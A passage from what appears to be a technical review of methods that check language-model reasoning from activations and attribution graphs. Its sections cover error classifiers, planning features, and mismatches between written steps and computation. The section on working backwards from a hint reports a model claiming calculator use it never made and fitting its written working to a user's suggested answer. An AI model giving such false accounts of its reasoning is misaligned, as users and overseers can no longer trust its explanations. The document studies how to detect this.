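| AUROC, CRV | 75.87 | 92.47 | 70.17 |
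| AUROC, best baseline | 58.81 | 76.45 | 62.55 |
| Correct steps flagged when catching 95% of errors, CRV | 79.17% | 37.09% | 79.61% |
| Same, best baseline | 88.42% | 63.33% | 86.34% |

CRV beats every baseline on all three datasets. On each dataset, the baseline with the highest AUROC used only the model's output scores. Probes trained on the average hidden state of a step did little better than guessing, with AUROCs of 53 to 56. Each probe used a single layer, and on two of the datasets the best layer was the token embeddings, which come before any of the model's computation. A stronger probe might have narrowed the gap with CRV.

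The comparison also lacks a baseline that uses only a step's length and its position in the solution. Longer steps have more token positions at which features can be active, so such a baseline could pick up some of the same signal. The Boolean result is also uncertain because Zhao and colleagues tested on a fifth of the data, which should contain only about 50 wrong steps.

### Rare errors and false alarms

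Among 10,000 Boolean steps, about 20 are wrong. If CRV's threshold is low enough to catch 19 of them, CRV also flags about 7,900 (79.17 percent) of the 9,980 correct steps. Only one flagged step in 417 is then wrong, compared with one in 500 among all steps. Someone checking every flagged step would still have to check about 79 percent of all the steps.

About 120 of every 10,000 arithmetic steps contain errors. To catch 114 of them, CRV also flags about 3,660 correct steps, so about one in 33 flagged steps contains an error. CRV may be more useful for deciding which steps not to check. It leaves about 6,220 correct steps and 6 errors unflagged, so about one in 1,000 unflagged steps contains an error, compared with one in 83 overall.

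This agrees with what Zhao and colleagues saw when they projected the measurements into two dimensions. The wrong steps lay among correct ones, but some correct steps lay in a region with almost no errors.

### Which measurements carry the signal

To find out which measurements matter, Zhao and colleagues left out one group at a time on the arithmetic data:

| Measurements | AUROC | Correct steps flagged when catching 95% of errors |
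|---|---|---|
| All three groups | 92.47 | 37.09% |
| Without global statistics | 89.62 | 44.54% |
| Without node statistics | 88.31 | 49.07% |
| Without topological statistics | 90.89 | 39.19% |

Node statistics matter most and topology least. Removing any one group causes only a small drop, so the groups probably overlap. The node group mixes measurements that need a graph, such as influence, with some that need only a list of active features, such as activation strength and counts per layer. Testing only the measurements that don't need a graph would show how much the edges contribute. Logistic regression on the same measurements did better than gradient boosting on Boolean steps (76.4) and GSM8K (73.8), so most of the signal doesn't require a complicated classifier.

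Another test suggests that part of the signal comes from the difficulty of a step. When Zhao and colleagues built the graph at the end of the previous step, before the model had written any of the step being checked, AUROC was 68.66 for Boolean, 85.95 for arithmetic and 70.32 for GSM8K. The GSM8K figure is as good as the one from the finished step. Since the model hasn't made the mistake yet at that point, the classifier may be detecting a plan that will lead to it, or just a complicated expression that the model is likely to get wrong.

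Transfer between tasks was weak. The table gives AUROC for each combination:

| Training data | Tested on Boolean | Tested on arithmetic | Tested on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 75.87 | 69.59 | 44.37 |
| Arithmetic | 61.58 | 92.47 | 57.04 |
| GSM8K | 45.77 | 55.11 | 70.17 |
| All three | 65.18 | 90.51 | 70.62 |

Scores below 50 mean the classifier tends to rate correct steps as more suspicious than wrong ones. Zhao and colleagues conclude that errors in different tasks leave different patterns. The classifier might instead have learned which kinds of step are hard in each dataset, which wouldn't transfer either. Either way, using CRV on a new task requires labelled errors from that task.

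### Two repaired calculations

Given the expression (7*((5+9)+7)), the model correctly added 5 and 9 but then multiplied 7 by 14 and eventually answered 105. CRV flagged the multiplication. Zhao and colleagues found that a last-layer feature they associated with multiplication was unusually active, and set it to zero just before the error. The model then added 7 to 14, multiplied the result by 7 and reached the correct answer, 147.

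In the second case, (-(5+(4*9))), the model reached 41 but then subtracted it from −1 and answered −42. When the researchers amplified a feature for multiplication, the model multiplied 41 by −1 and gave the correct answer, −41.

These repairs show that the features can change the next step. Zhao and colleagues also regard them as evidence that the patterns CRV detects help to cause the errors. But in the first case, the feature was in the last MLP layer, whose output is used only to compute token scores, so setting it to zero could only change which word came next, perhaps from "Multiply" to "Add". Banning the word "Multiply" at that point might have worked just as well. The researchers report no success rate and no comparison with other features, so it isn't clear how often such repairs work. The repairs also don't test statistics such as density or average influence, because no one can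 change these without changing particular nodes and edges.

### Graphs of answers from retrieved documents

A model that answers from retrieved documents can be wrong even when those documents contain the evidence. Hu and colleagues looked for unsupported claims in such answers using the relevance of one span to another. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) examines the shape of the attribution graph instead.

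One study used 500 correct and 500 incorrect answers from Llama 3 8B Instruct on each of three sets of questions that require combining several passages. It calculated attributions between transcoder features, then summed them by token to get a token graph. The graphs for correct answers had longer paths, denser connections and fewer groups of three nodes with no edges among them. They also had lower maximum PageRank scores, so less of the flow was concentrated on a single node. On one set, correct answers used more features in the middle layers, while incorrect answers relied more on early layers.

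A neural network trained on these graphs classified answers as right or wrong. Its accuracy was on average 11.53 percent higher than when the model judged its own answer with "Yes" or "No". Self-judgement is a weak baseline, since the graph network was trained on labelled examples without giving the model any. Guo and colleagues give no results for a trained probe on hidden states or a classifier that uses only the length of the prompt and answer, so we can't tell whether the graph itself is responsible for the improvement.

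They also used their findings to change how the model attends. In early layers, they increased attention within the question by 50 percent and halved attention to the retrieved text. In later layers, they strengthened the question's influence on the answer. On 667 questions with both relevant and distracting passages, accuracy rose from 56.5 to 61.6 percent, or about 34 more correct answers. However, they had studied the model's errors on a dataset of the same 667 questions, so the gain might be smaller on new ones. The experiment supports their account of attention but doesn't show that a deeper or denser graph makes an answer correct.

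### Predicting which steps matter

A correct step may still be irrelevant to the answer. Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, call a step important if the model needs it to reach the correct answer. To find these steps, they take the shortest opening part of a solution that is enough to reach the answer, then try removing its steps one by one. They leave a step out if the model still answers correctly at least four times out of five and still assigns the remaining text a fairly high probability. The second condition rules out shortcuts such as keeping only a sentence that states the answer.

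To decide which steps to remove first, they compute

influence(i → j) = ‖∂(sum of the token probabilities in step j) / ∂(input vectors of step i)‖.

This measures how sensitive the later step is to small changes in the earlier one. Across five models and two sets of maths problems, the remaining steps made up 18 to 31 percent of the opening part. This was a smaller share than random removal left in nine of ten comparisons, usually by two to four percentage points. When Gemini 2.5 Pro read the text and ranked the steps, more steps remained than with random removal in all ten comparisons.

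Nikankin and colleagues then trained a probe to recognise important steps from the average activations of all layers. It was right at least 80 percent of the time on a balanced set, where guessing gives 50 percent. Accuracy fell by 10 to 20 points if the model read the step without the preceding text. Length, position and similar surface properties predicted importance better than chance but much less accurately than the probe did. The probe reads the activations before the model writes any later steps, so the activations apparently contain some information about which steps the model will need.

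The data leave out steps that passed the first selection but turned out to be removable, so the probe didn't have to classify many of the borderline cases. Gemini was right at most 60 percent of the time, but it had no labelled examples to learn from.

Nikankin and colleagues trained a probe on the activations of a second model that had read only the problem and the first model's written reasoning. This probe predicted the first model's important steps as well as a probe on the first model's own activations did. The information about importance must therefore be in the text, though it may take a large language model's activations to make it easy to extract. Nikankin and colleagues conclude instead that activations contain information about importance that the text doesn't reveal.

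### Classifiers that use text or hidden states

Khanmohammadi and colleagues compared many ways of predicting whether a reasoning model's final answer is correct. They collected 347,496 reasoning traces from six models with 4 to 33 billion parameters, covering medicine, finance, law, mathematics and general knowledge. The test questions came from different datasets than the training questions, which makes the task harder. The table shows AUROC as a percentage, averaged over models and datasets:

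| Method | What it uses | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Text encoder | The written reasoning | 67.2 |
| Simple graph network | Hidden states of passages, joined in order | 65.9 |
| Graph network with logical and semantic edges | Hidden states of passages | 65.6 |
| Convolutional network | Hidden states in sequence, without a graph | 65.3 |
| Convolutional network | Statistics of the token probabilities | 63.9 |
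| Stated confidence | The model's own estimate | 60.3 |
| Passage-by-passage probe | One hidden state at a time | 59.8 |

The top four methods differed by less than two points, and results varied by two to four points between models, so their order may not be reliable. More complicated graphs didn't help. The best-calibrated method combined the text encoder with information about the order of passages. Its stated probabilities still differed from the actual rate of correct answers by an average of 14.8 percentage points, which is too much for high-stakes use.

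The nodes in these graphs contain hidden states, but the edges come from the order or content of the passages, not from the model's computation as in an attribution graph. The results therefore show that putting hidden states into a graph adds little, but they don't show whether edges extracted from the computation would add more.

*Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* uses graphs derived from text, not hidden states. A graph network uses the positions, connections and edge types in these graphs to predict whether the final answer is right. On graduate-level science questions, its predictions were correct for 64.8 to 70.5 percent of traces, depending on the model that wrote them. A classifier based on length reached 57.6 to 65.9 percent. In traces with wrong answers, the network's attention was higher on steps that merged many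 earlier lines of reasoning.

The same kind of graph was almost useless for finding the error itself. A version trained to classify steps recognised only 7 to 8 percent of those that contained a false or partly false claim. An arithmetic mistake can leave the dependencies between steps unchanged, and a graph that omits the content of the steps then can't show the mistake.

In *LCoT-GV*, Jaulmes and Alam (2026) found that structure alone can also be a poor guide to the final answer. Their graph network averaged 77 percent accuracy when each node included an embedding of its text. Replacing the embeddings with structural data, such as a node's position and number of connections, reduced this to between 53 and 55 percent. Structure alone did clearly better than guessing only on programming problems, at 66 to 70 percent. Their different method of drawing edges may explain part of the difference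 between the two results.

### What internal evidence adds

The errors in the problems CRV was tested on can be found without looking at the model's internals. A program can check the expressions, and the GSM8K labels come from a language model that read the text. Zhao and colleagues compared CRV with methods based on output scores and hidden states, but not with a verifier that reads the steps. Guo and colleagues also got their labels from a language model, which judged the answers. A high score against such labels shows that activations contain signs of an error, but not that they contain anything a reader of the text would miss.

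A direct test would train a classifier on the text alone, then add the internal measurements and check whether it does better on the same steps. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning* comes close by combining its text-derived graph with the entropy of the model's predictions. The two scores had a correlation of only −0.16, so they could complement each other. When the researchers used them to choose the best of five answers to each of 600 questions, accuracy was 54.5 percent with the graph alone and 56.1 percent with the combination, or about ten more correct answers. The gain is small, and entropy can be computed from the output probabilities without extracting an internal graph.

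Internal measurements have a clearer advantage for changing the model. A verifier that reads the text can reject "7 * 14 = 98", but it can't identify a feature to suppress. CRV identified one, and suppressing it corrected the error in a single example. To show that the graph is good at finding such features, researchers would have to repeat the procedure on many errors and compare the features it finds with equally active features picked without the graph.

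## Matching activations to reasoning steps, and how the match fails

To judge a step such as "7 * 14 = 98", CRV builds its graph at the step's last token, while the importance probe of Nikankin and colleagues averages activations over all the step's tokens. Both methods assume that the computation behind a step happens at that step's tokens. But the model may compute a result long before writing it, or write a step that it never carried out. Even when the computation does happen at those tokens, a researcher can miss it by dividing the text into steps at the wrong places or averaging over too many tokens.

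### Where one step ends

A transformer processes tokens, so the researcher has to decide how to divide them into steps, and that choice determines which dependencies the graph can show. For example, "Dallas is in Texas, so the capital is Austin" contains a whole inference. The graph can include an edge from Texas to Austin if the researcher splits the sentence at the comma, but not if the whole sentence is one node.

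*ReasoningFlow* is a scheme for annotating written reasoning as a graph. It usually treats a sentence as one node, but splits a sentence whose clauses serve different purposes, as in "Therefore, x should be 17, but I should double-check." Under its rules, a language model splits a sentence that states a fact and then reasons from it ("Since the speed of light is …, the kinetic energy is …"), but leaves it whole if the premise comes second ("This calculation seems off, because …"). Whether the graph shows this kind of dependence as an edge therefore depends on the order of the clauses.

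The researchers compared where the model and a person split the text into steps. In 95.6 percent of the mismatches, one had split a sentence that the other had left whole, and the model made the extra split in about two-thirds of these cases. The researchers judged the resulting graphs to be compatible but didn't measure this. In their example, the extra split mainly added an edge between the two halves. Their human annotators agreed closely on nodes and edges, but this doesn't test the step boundaries, because they all worked from one person's segmentation.

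A graph built from activations could be more sensitive to how the text is cut into steps than a graph drawn from the text itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Texas feature has an activation of 6 on the token "Texas" and zero elsewhere. Its average over the four tokens of "Dallas is in Texas" is 1.5. Over the full ten-token sentence, counting the comma, it is 0.6. With a detection threshold of 1, the researcher would find Texas in the short step and miss it in the long one. Keeping token-level scores and grouping them afterwards lets the researcher try several cuts without running the model again. An edge that appears under only one cut probably reflects that cut.

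### Averages that stop changing

Some probes use the average of all the activations so far, to capture the state of the reasoning at each step. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, explain why this average becomes less useful as the text gets longer. If step t has L(t) tokens and an average vector s(t), and the text so far has N(t) tokens, the running average z changes by

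z(t) − z(t−1) = [L(t) / N(t)] · (s(t) − z(t−1)).

If the steps are equally long, the second step moves the running average half of the way towards its own vector, the tenth moves it a tenth of the way, and the 32nd moves it only about 3 percent. (One of the models studied wrote 32 steps on average.) The averages for late steps are therefore nearly identical, even if the steps have little in common. A researcher can spot this saturation by checking whether consecutive averages grow steadily more similar, whatever the text is about.

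Averaging within a single step causes a milder version of the problem. Each token's vector can carry information from earlier tokens, so information that enters at the first token can persist in every vector in the step, while information that enters at the last token is only in the last vector. In a simplified model of a ten-token step, the first token's contribution has a weight of 1 in the average and the last token's has a weight of 0.1.

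Lu and colleagues therefore use only the tokens of the current step and give later ones more weight. Token j of a step with L tokens gets a weight proportional to

exp((j − 1) / (L − 1)),

so the last token counts about 2.7 times as much as the first. They then rescale the result to length 1. To test this, they trained probes to detect sentences that introduce incorrect or unsupported information, with labels from Claude 4.5. The table gives AUROC in percent:

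| Model | Average of all text so far | Weighted average within the step |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.27 | 87.83 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 80.95 | 86.70 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | 90.38 | 93.27 |

Most of the gain seems to come from dropping the earlier steps, and the exponential weights add comparatively little. On Llama, the last token's vector alone reached 85.54, and taking the maximum of each vector entry within the step reached 86.23.

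Late steps remain difficult even with this remedy. When Lu and colleagues divided the Llama traces into thirds, AUROC fell from about 89 in the first third to about 82 in the last with every averaging method they compared. Saturation can't be the only cause, since some of these methods leave out the earlier steps. Each token's vector also depends on earlier text through attention, and late errors may be harder to recognise. F1 rose from below 35 percent to nearly 78, but Lu and colleagues attribute this partly to errors being more common late in a trace, so the rise doesn't show that late steps are easier.

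The running average does better on questions about the whole text so far. It scored 86.71 on Llama when predicting whether the reasoning up to a given point had gone wrong, compared with 87.30 for the method Lu and colleagues designed for this task.

### Results that come early or never appear

Averaging activations over a step's tokens, however it is done, cannot recover a result that the model represents at other tokens. Lindsey and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku complete a couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". Features for "rabbit", the last word of the second line, were already active on the newline between the two lines. Suppressing these features and activating one for "green" changed the ending only when done at that newline. An average over the words of the second line would miss the plan, and the choice to assign the newline to the first line or the second is arbitrary.

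*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* sets two tests for whether such an activation is a plan:

- In forward planning, a representation of a future word causes the model to write that word later on, after at least one other token.
- In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write the words that prepare for it.

When a model writes "The capital of Texas is Austin", it might represent Austin as early as the word "Texas", and removing this representation might stop it from writing "Austin". That would be forward planning. It would be backward planning only if the representation also caused the model to write "is", which is unlikely because "is" would come next whatever the capital was.

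The researchers applied these tests to five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. One prompt was "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model should write "an" because the word after it is "accountant". The two smallest models always wrote "a". The largest wrote "an" in more than 80 percent of the cases that required it. In its attribution graph, features for "accountant" activated features that promote "an".

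Setting the features for the planned word to zero made a correct "an" less likely. Multiplying them by five made "an" more likely where a model had got it wrong, but multiplying random features didn't help. The effect was much weaker when the researchers held all other features fixed, so a direct link from "accountant" to "an" can't explain most of it.

When the right article was "a", these interventions had almost no effect, although about as many planning features were active. The model probably writes "a" by default. A representation of an upcoming result can therefore be present without influencing the words before it.

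The same was largely true of longer plans. For rhyming couplets, the researchers replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line with those for another rhyme. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40 percent of the time, while the largest normally rhymed about 60 percent of the time. This is forward planning, but the second lines written with the replaced features didn't prepare for the new rhyme any better than the original lines did. With the features still replaced, the models completed both kinds of line with the new rhyme equally often. In a chain of reasoning, a result might likewise be active well before the sentence that states it and have no effect on the steps in between.

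Decoding a future result is even weaker evidence. The researchers trained probes to predict which of four animals a model would introduce in the next sentence of a story, using the activations at the last token of the prompt. On Llama 3 8B, the F1 scores were between 0.6 and 0.7 in nearly all layers. They then replaced that token's activations at every layer with those from a prompt that led to a different animal. In every model they tested, this produced the other animal less than 10 percent of the time. Other token positions may also have held the information, but the activations the probes read mostly didn't determine the animal.

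To find results that the model computes before writing them, researchers have to search the positions before a step as well as the step's own tokens, and then intervene at the position where they find the result. If the model never writes the result, as with Texas in the Dallas question, no step matches it, and the feature graph needs a node that the step graph doesn't have.

### Two routes and no carrying step

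Sometimes the text describes a step that the model doesn't seem to carry out. Asked for 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 95. Asked how it got there, it described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. Lindsey and colleagues traced the answer and found two routes:

```
36, 59  --->  about 36 + about 60  --->  near 92  ----+

+--->  95
6, 9  ----->  6 + 9  ----------------->  ends in 5  --+
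```

One route estimates the size of the sum and the other computes its last digit. Only one number near 92 ends in 5, so the two results together give the answer. The school method needs the carried 1 to compute the tens digit, but in the graph the size estimate doesn't depend on the last digit, and no node represents carrying. A probe might still find a "carry" in the activations, because the digits 6 and 9 determine whether there is one.

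The interventions described earlier don't fully settle the question. Suppressing the features for the final 6 changed the answer to 98, but the school method would also give 98 for final digits of 9 and 9, because 18 carries a 1 as well. Suppressing the last-digit features left the rough-size route mostly intact, which is stronger evidence for two separate routes. A sharper test would replace the features for 6 + 9 with features for a pair that doesn't carry, such as 1 + 2. The school method would then give 83, while the two routes should give 93.

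Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add through a separate process. The explanation also came after the answer, so the model couldn't have used it to work the answer out. If the model had written out the carrying first, later forward passes could have read the carried 1 from the text, and the written steps might have matched the activations better.

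The match also fails in the other direction, because the model can use one feature in many kinds of text. The feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 was also active in a journal citation that contained no written addition. The citation was to volume 36 of *Polymer*, and the model had to predict the year, 1995. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume, gives 1995. Replacing this feature with one for 9 + 9 changed the prediction to 1998.

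It is therefore safer to match a group of features to a group of steps, and to test cases where two methods predict different results. A missing carrying node in the graph is weaker evidence against carrying than a failed prediction would be, because error nodes could hide such a node and a transcoder may not use the same method as the original layer.

### Working backwards from a hint

When a model writes out its working before the answer, the steps can appear in the reverse of the order in which it computed them. Lindsey and colleagues compared three cases in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one, the model needed the square root of 0.64, and the graph showed that it actually computed the square root of 64.

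The other two problems required the cosine of 23423, which the model can't calculate directly. Without a hint, it wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had none, and the graph showed no sign of a calculation. In the third case, the user claimed to have worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and multiplied it by 5 to get 4. The graph showed that it had got 0.8 by dividing the suggested answer by 5:

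```
In the text:    cosine = 0.8  --->  0.8 x 5  --->  4
In the graph:   hint of 4  --->  4 / 5  --->  0.8
```

Inhibiting the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 moved the model away from 0.8. When the researchers varied the suggested answer, the written working for the cosine problem always ended at the user's suggestion, but the model always reached the correct answer to the square-root problem, despite some second-guessing.

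Varying the hint is enough to show that the written working depended on it, and this requires no access to activations. The graph adds the mechanism, which is the division by 5. It also shows the correct direction of the arrow between the cosine and the final answer, which a step graph drawn from the text alone would reverse.

Lindsey and colleagues chose these three examples and already had a clear idea of what they might find. The graph holds attention fixed, so it doesn't explain why the model attended to the hint. It also can't prove that the model did no calculation in the calculator case. The model might, for example, have favoured digits common in cosines, through features that the transcoder missed.

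### When the text and the activations give different graphs

*ReasoningFlow* makes the largest comparison of the two kinds of graph. Its edges are discourse relations, which describe what one step does for another in the text, such as following from an earlier step, carrying out a plan, or checking or contradicting a result. Language models annotated 1,260 traces this way. The researchers also computed attention-masking scores between steps for two 32-billion-parameter models, QwQ and Qwen2.5, on competition maths problems and graduate-level science questions. They then tested whether the pairs with high scores were the pairs joined in the annotated graph.

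The masking scores did better than chance, but chance is a weak baseline because so few pairs of steps are joined. On the maths problems, QwQ wrote about 456 steps per trace on average, which gives roughly 100,000 pairs. With between 1.3 and 2 incoming edges per step, fewer than 1 percent of these pairs are joined. A stronger baseline ignores the model and links each step to a fixed number of the steps just before it (one, two, three and so on). The masking scores did no better than this baseline for either model on either set of questions.

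The masking scores may be causing the mismatch. The researchers averaged the logarithms of the KL divergences, which Wei and colleagues found to be the worse version, and masking also counts indirect influence.

Repeated facts probably also cause mismatches. Under the annotation rules, the edge starts at the earliest statement of a fact, but that statement may get a low masking score if the trace repeats the fact later.

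The annotated graph is also an imperfect reference. On human-annotated traces, the best language model reached an F1 score of only 0.646 for edges and their types. The researchers also told the model that source steps usually lie close to the step they support. This is probably true, but it could make the model miss distant sources, which would favour the nearest-step baseline.

The researchers used the annotated graphs to track what happened to errors in DeepSeek-R1's maths traces. The share of errors with no path to a final answer was similar whether the annotator was Gemini (89.3 percent) or GPT-5.1 (89.7 percent), but the share that led to a wrong final answer fell from 7.0 percent with Gemini to 1.1 percent with GPT-5.1. Broad patterns may stay the same when the annotator changes, even if particular paths differ.

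The researchers conclude that the text and the computation have different structures. Their best evidence comes from checking by hand 30 pairs of steps that had some of the highest masking scores but no edge in the annotated graph. Only 23.3 percent were annotation errors. In the rest, the two steps were either clearly unconnected or connected only through other steps. They don't report how many pairs fell into each group, which matters because masking should pick up indirect connections.

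The addition and cosine examples make a real difference plausible, but this comparison can't separate it from the effects of faults in the scores and annotations. It does show that masking scores can't substitute for a graph of the text's logic. Researchers could learn more by comparing only pairs of steps that are the same distance apart. If steps ten sentences apart scored higher when an edge joined them than when none did, the scores would contain information beyond distance. The 31 human-annotated traces would be a cleaner reference for this test.

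### Checking a claimed match

Suppose someone claims that a pattern of activations corresponds to the step "Dallas is in Texas", and that it feeds the later step that names Austin. Four checks would show how far to believe this:

1. **Cut the text differently.** Repeat the analysis with clauses as steps, then with sentences and with longer passages. The link should remain under every cut that keeps the two statements in separate steps.
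2. **Compare with the nearest step.** The method should find true links more accurately than a rule that joins each step to the ones just before it. It should also be able to tell linked pairs from unlinked pairs at the same distance.
3. **Intervene.** Replace the Texas pattern with one for California and predict the result in advance: the later step should name Sacramento. A change of the same size in an unrelated direction should not have this effect. If the model has already written "Texas", it may read the state from the text, so a failed prediction is harder to interpret than a successful one.
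4. **Reword the problem.** The same pattern should appear when the question has the same meaning but different words, and the same intervention should still work.

The last check should allow for some differences between graphs, because pruned graphs vary more than the activations behind them. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features they had grouped as multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs. Comparing only the graphs would therefore underestimate how much the three computations had in common. Interventions gave more consistent results across languages. When the researchers suppressed the antonym features and activated synonym features from an English prompt, the model gave a suitable synonym in each language.
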